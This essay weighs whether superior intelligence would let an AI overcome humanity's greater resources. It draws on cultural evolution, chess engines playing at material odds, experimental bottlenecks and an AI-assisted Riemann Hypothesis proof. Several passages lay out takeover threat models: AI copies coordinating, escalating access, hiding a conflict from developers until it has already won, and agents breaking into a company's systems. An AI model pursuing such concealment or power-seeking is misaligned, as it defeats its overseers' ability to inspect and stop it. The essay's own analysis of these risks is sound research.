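Culture depends on brains that can learn and improve it. A chimpanzee could not have learned from the Netsilik what Amundsen did. Henrich doesn't deny this. He argues that cumulative culture started without any special genetic change, and that the growing body of knowledge then favoured larger brains, which could store and pass on more of it. If he is right, culture and intelligence each increased the other for around two million years, and it makes little sense to credit only one of them for human power.

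Yudkowsky was also writing about the species. His "Squishy Things" reached the Moon as a group, and he uses "intelligence" broadly enough to include the ability to learn from others. Read this way, claim 1 is consistent with the evidence on culture. But it then implies little about what a single clever mind can do, although many readers take it to be about that.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can have drinks delivered from across the world. Bob's power comes from the intelligence of many people who lived between Alice's time and his, and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. Human-level intelligence without that inheritance, Grace writes, gets you "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." She adds that the Manhattan Project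 took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians, working on it.

Unlike Alice, an AI would start with much of the culture that Franklin's men lacked, because developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing. That writing leaves out some knowledge, such as habits that people pick up by watching one another and know-how that exists only in the layout of a factory. Grace's best guess is still that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. And while a child needs years to learn what its parents know, developers can copy a trained AI, with everything it has learned, as often as their computers allow.

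*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* presents these models as the latest in a line of inventions, from writing and print to Internet search, that help people learn from one another. An AI can be such a technology and also use what it has learned to act for itself. The cultural account of human power is therefore less reassuring about AI than it first seems. It gives us reason to expect less from one isolated mind, but a large population of AI copies that share their discoveries would have most of what Henrich thinks made humans powerful.

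### A threshold or a slope?

How much we can learn from the human past about minds beyond the human level depends on how culture began to accumulate. Suppose a population adds a share *g* to its stock of technique each year and loses a share *l* through forgetting, bad copying and early deaths. The stock then grows at the rate *g* − *l*, so it compounds if *g* is even slightly larger than *l* and shrinks towards what individuals can work out for themselves if *l* is larger, as it seems to have been for the Polar Inuit after the epidemic. A modest improvement in learning or language could have been enough to make human ancestors' stock of technique grow instead of shrink, and the gap in power between humans and chimpanzees would then be far larger than the gap in intelligence that caused it.

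On the threshold reading, that crossing explains almost all of human power. Language and culture made accumulation possible in a one-time change, and any mind past that point can take part. A smarter mind would add little, because progress depends mostly on how many people contribute and how long experiments take. On the other reading, *g* keeps rising as minds improve beyond the threshold. Raising growth from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent a year would halve the doubling time, and a population of smarter minds would eventually far surpass humans.

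The post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which fits both readings, is a single case. Grace looks at other species that differ in intelligence and notes that elephants do not rule gnats, and Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees and mice. This is some evidence for a threshold, since intelligence seems to bring little control over other species until culture accumulates. But the evidence comes only from animals less intelligent than humans, so it cannot show whether returns to intelligence continue above the human level.

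To tell the readings apart, researchers would have to vary intelligence while holding culture fixed. Among people, that means comparing inventors who have similar training and colleagues. Henrich reports that innovators do not have the highest IQs but tend to have contacts in different intellectual communities. He also reports that larger and denser populations tend to produce more patents. These findings favour the threshold reading. Yudkowsky could reply that all humans are so close together on his scale that differences between them reveal little about a much smarter mind.

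AI makes a wider comparison possible. Researchers could give successive models the same library and tools, run the same number of copies of each, and measure how much each model adds to the stock of useful techniques. If the additions kept growing as models passed the best humans, greater intelligence would still be bringing returns. If they levelled off while more copies or more laboratory time still helped, the threshold reading would look more plausible. The answer probably differs between fields. Grace expects much more room for improvement where thinking speed is the bottleneck than in weather forecasting, where chaos limits what anyone can predict. She also doubts that faster thinking would speed up medicine as much, and a technology that depends on slow experiments can advance only as fast as they do.

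## Does greater intelligence overcome greater resources?

Claims 2 and 3 are about what happens when one mind is smarter than another. The most familiar examples are differences in intelligence between people, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in May 2026 that these examples count against both claims.

Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin the most intelligent people alive, and Patel adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person in history. Under that definition, claim 2 is trivially true, because it means only that power brings power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the claim is no longer trivial, but it looks false, since physicists do not run the world. Patel suspects that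 extreme power may correlate more with height than with this kind of intelligence.

One way out is to measure ability separately from results. Stalin's career shows what he achieved from one starting point in one country. To call him a genius at getting his way, we would need some reason to think he would also have succeeded from many others. Games allow that test, unlike history, because the same player can start from many different positions.

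Patel attributes power to authority and trust. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, yet Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with success among nations. Some of the national correlation may exist because rich countries can feed and school their children better, which raises IQ. Patel concludes that automated firms will probably outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and he doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

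One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader argued, correctly, that intelligence isn't a weak influence just because charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power also matter. Height may predict little about success among professional basketball players because few short people get that far, and the same could be true of intelligence among heads of government.

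The same reader accepted that groups of AIs are the better model but did not find it reassuring, because one AI can copy itself and share memories and so is already a group. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay argued that human projects need people with different abilities, so power goes to whoever can direct the others. Thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals would not need such a leader, and each could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people. If the copies do share goals, they can trust one another, but they would still need voters, courts and banks to deal with them, so Patel's point about authority holds.

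### Power that other people grant

Much human power is granted by others, and the essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* calls this "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move money because banks respond to his passwords and signature. A cleverer person without them cannot move that money. The title borrows a term from computer security, where privilege escalation means gaining permissions that a system's owner never gave you. On this account, an intelligent outsider gains power mainly by finding ways around restrictions on access.

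The outsider starts with a serious disadvantage because assets help people acquire more assets. The essay suggests that power usually grows roughly in proportion to itself, or d*P*/d*t* = *kP*. If two parties have the same *k*, the ratio of their power stays the same. Suppose existing institutions have a million times the resources of a newcomer and grow by 3 per cent a year. A newcomer that doubles its resources every year will need about 21 years to catch up, and one that doubles them every month will need about 20 months. The institutions could try to stop it at any time before then. Claim 3 therefore requires either very fast growth or a sudden jump.

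According to the essay, a superintelligence could probably make such a jump, for example by inventing nanotechnology, but it is unclear whether any individual in history has done anything so drastic and rapid. National leaders may be hard to persuade that superintelligence could cause extinction because they know from experience how rarely anyone gets around the locks. The essay adds that the self-taught outsiders who worry most about AI may have the opposite bias.

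Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) makes a related objection using Clausewitz's idea of friction, the many ways the world resists a plan. He complains that in stories of AI takeover only the humans meet friction, even though the AI depends on people for every physical act. People lie, panic and cheat. Uber and Lyft drivers, for instance, colluded to raise prices by tricking the software that managed them. His main example is Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which he planned almost alone, relying on subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear.

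That example doesn't support the conclusion well. Putin had the larger army but badly wrong beliefs, so his failure shows how resources can be wasted without good predictions, and prediction is half of what Yudkowsky means by intelligence. But Elkus is right that a planner who works through other people inherits their errors and dishonesty, and more intelligence would reduce this problem without removing it. He does not claim to have refuted the takeover scenarios.

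### Chess without a queen

Chess at material odds, where the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, can test whether intelligence overcomes resources in a way that history can't. Ratings measure players' skill when both sides start equal, and odds games show how much material an advantage in skill is worth.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster, where the amateur should expect to lose whatever the details. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, tested the comparison in 2023 by playing the chess engine Stockfish 14 at full strength. Titotal's rating is about 1100 and Stockfish's about 3550, so with equal material titotal should win roughly one game in 1.3 million. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten when it played without its queen.

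Titotal won by exchanging pieces. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and each side starts with 39. Stockfish without a queen has 30, so the human leads by 30 per cent. Once the players have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18 and the lead is 50 per cent. The engine also has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

When Stockfish gave up two bishops instead, titotal won two games and lost two. When it gave up a rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game. Until then titotal was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material, and by the time the extra rook became useful, titotal had lost most of the lead. Resources, such as an army that has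 to be mobilised, count only if their owner can use them in time.

Resources are also worth more to skilled players. Titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near the level of an International Master, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

### An engine that expects mistakes

Stockfish was not built to play from a losing position. It searches for the move that holds up best against perfect replies, but when it is a queen down, every move loses to such replies, so it has little basis for choosing one that would confuse a person.

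The developers of Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, have trained versions of it for handicap games. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that these versions trained against Maia, a set of programs that imitate human players, and so learned which positions people get wrong. Until recently, the commenter adds, they played worse if they calculated too far ahead, because they found the refutations of their own best traps. Information about the opponent helped them more than extra accuracy did, which supports Yudkowsky's decision to count understanding people as part of intelligence.

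Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes, a human needs to be close to International Master strength to break even against the version of Leela that plays without a queen. Titotal, rated about 1100, easily beat Stockfish with the same advantage. The fast clock explains some of this gap, but a difference of well over 1,000 rating points suggests that Leela's training explains much of it too.

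The tournament, on 29 November 2025, was a stricter test. Human players at a chess club in Jerusalem competed for prize money, with 90 minutes each per game plus 30 seconds a move. LeelaRookOdds started each game without one of its rooks, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. Against opponents with an average rating of 2166, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

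The engine scored 22 points from 31 games, or 0.71. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores a fraction *s* is performing 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)) points above the opposition. Here that is 400 × log₁₀(0.71/0.29), or about 155 points. Adding this to the opposition's rating of 2166 gives a performance rating of 2321, which is the standard of a good master, even though the engine started every game a rook down. With so few games, the figure could easily be off by 100 points. It may also be too low, because 12 of the 17 players who received a rook were aged 12 to 23 and had probably improved faster than their ratings.

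The humans did much better with more time. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the same engine's performance rating was 2909, almost 600 points higher. People given an hour and a half find many of the defences they miss in three minutes. Even so, nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy score below 97 per cent on the website's measure, and some players lost with scores above 90.

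| Engine and handicap | Opponents' rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish without a queen | about 1100 | Human won 9 of 10 |
| Stockfish without two bishops | about 1100 | Human won about half |
| Stockfish without a rook | about 1100 | Human won about 2% |
| LeelaRookOdds, long games | 2166 on average | Engine scored 71% |
| LeelaRookOdds, blitz | 2714 on average | Engine scored 75% |

Results from ordinary online games probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players who start winning may move on to smaller handicaps for Leela while those who keep losing carry on, and that many may blunder because they copy Leela's fast pace. Leela can also lose when its handicap is very large. One commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat it on about the tenth try when it had neither bishops nor knights. With so few pieces, Leela had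 only a handful of possible moves each turn, so its superhuman search was much less useful and the commenter could check that each move was safe.

Chess supports claim 2, since more skill reliably overcomes a larger handicap. It supports claim 3 less well, because the handicap that a given lead in skill can overcome depends on how much time the players have, how well the stronger player understands the weaker one, and whether the weaker player knows how to use an advantage. Some handicaps, like Carlsen's lone king, are too large for any lead in skill to overcome.

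### From the board to the world

Titotal says the real world favors the smarter side more than chess does, because it has secrets, new technology, betrayal and far more possible strategies. A player who is a rook down cannot earn another rook or bribe one of the opponent's, whereas an AI short of money might make some. But the AI's starting handicap could be much worse than a missing queen. An AI caught early might face the world's combined militaries while it still depended on people for electricity and computers, and titotal remarks that it would be hard to stop a missile heading for its servers through intelligence alone. Humans could also get help, including from less intelligent AI that they control.

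Some of titotal's readers replied that a superintelligence would hide the conflict until it had already won. In chess, both players know when the game begins. This may be the most important difference between chess and a real conflict, because an AI that stayed hidden could build up its own resources first and never have to compete at a large disadvantage. But the reply assumes that the AI can already hide the conflict from developers who own the computers it runs on and can inspect them.

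Nobody knows how far skill at real-world tasks can rise above the human level. The blog Noahpinion quotes a conjecture that intelligence has an upper bound and that improving it is like making a ball rounder, with each improvement eventually mattering less. Smart humans would then be fairly near the limit, although machines would keep other advantages such as speed and perfect memory. Chess gives us a reason not to assume this, because even in a small game that people have studied for centuries, the best human players were far from the limit. Carlsen, the best of them, is rated about 2850, some 700 points below Stockfish.

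### Proofs and drug trials

A different objection is that thinking is seldom what holds people back. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, calls the opposite belief "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, he quotes a scenario much like the protein-ordering one in Yudkowsky's 2007 talk and replies that not much will happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading the current literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take months or years, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider.

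If a fraction *x* of a project's time goes on work that thinking cannot speed up, even instant thinking makes the project at most 1/*x* times faster. When experiments take half the time, the limit is a factor of two. A better thinker can also reduce *x* by choosing more informative experiments or avoiding pointless ones, a possibility Kelly's argument leaves out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in October 2024 that people ask of each task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The economist Benjamin Jones opens a paper on AI by quoting this passage.

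Yudkowsky's 2007 essay lists a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis beside cures for cancer and ageing. The hypothesis concerns how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a known formula, and it had been open for more than 150 years. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later, after several independent programs had checked it.

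The work took about six weeks. In his announcement, Alpöge (2026) says that he chose the line of attack and found the right setting for it, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. They built on earlier mathematics, including a result that OpenAI had published in October, so the proof depended on cumulative culture as well as a powerful mind. Few people expected a proof so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus was still projecting a solution in about 2035 just before the announcement.

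Medicine has moved more slowly. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the first patient a dose of rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. AI helped to find the drug, which is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The trial is to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and follow each for 52 weeks to measure how fast their lung capacity declines, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 (2026). The full results cannot arrive until a year after the last patient joins, however clever the drug's designers were. Even if the drug works, it would treat one lung disease, which is far less than curing cancer or ageing.

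Kelly's objection therefore holds for medicine but not for mathematics, where a computer can check an answer in a day without waiting for a cell to grow. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded to the proof by saying that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. How long a test takes and what resources it needs matter as much as whether it exists. A drug trial is a definite test too, but it takes a year and hundreds of patients. AI research is in between, since many software experiments are quick but training a large model takes a great deal of time and computing power.

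For claim 3, the important tasks are the ones that bring control. Several of these, such as persuading people, trading and breaking into computers, give quick feedback, whereas building a factory or a new weapon does not. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had broken into a real company's systems that July. This answers the essay's question about whether an AI can do anything interesting over the Internet without a robot body. Such a break-in is literally privilege escalation, but turning that access into lasting control is harder, because the owners can change the passwords, call the police or switch the machines off.
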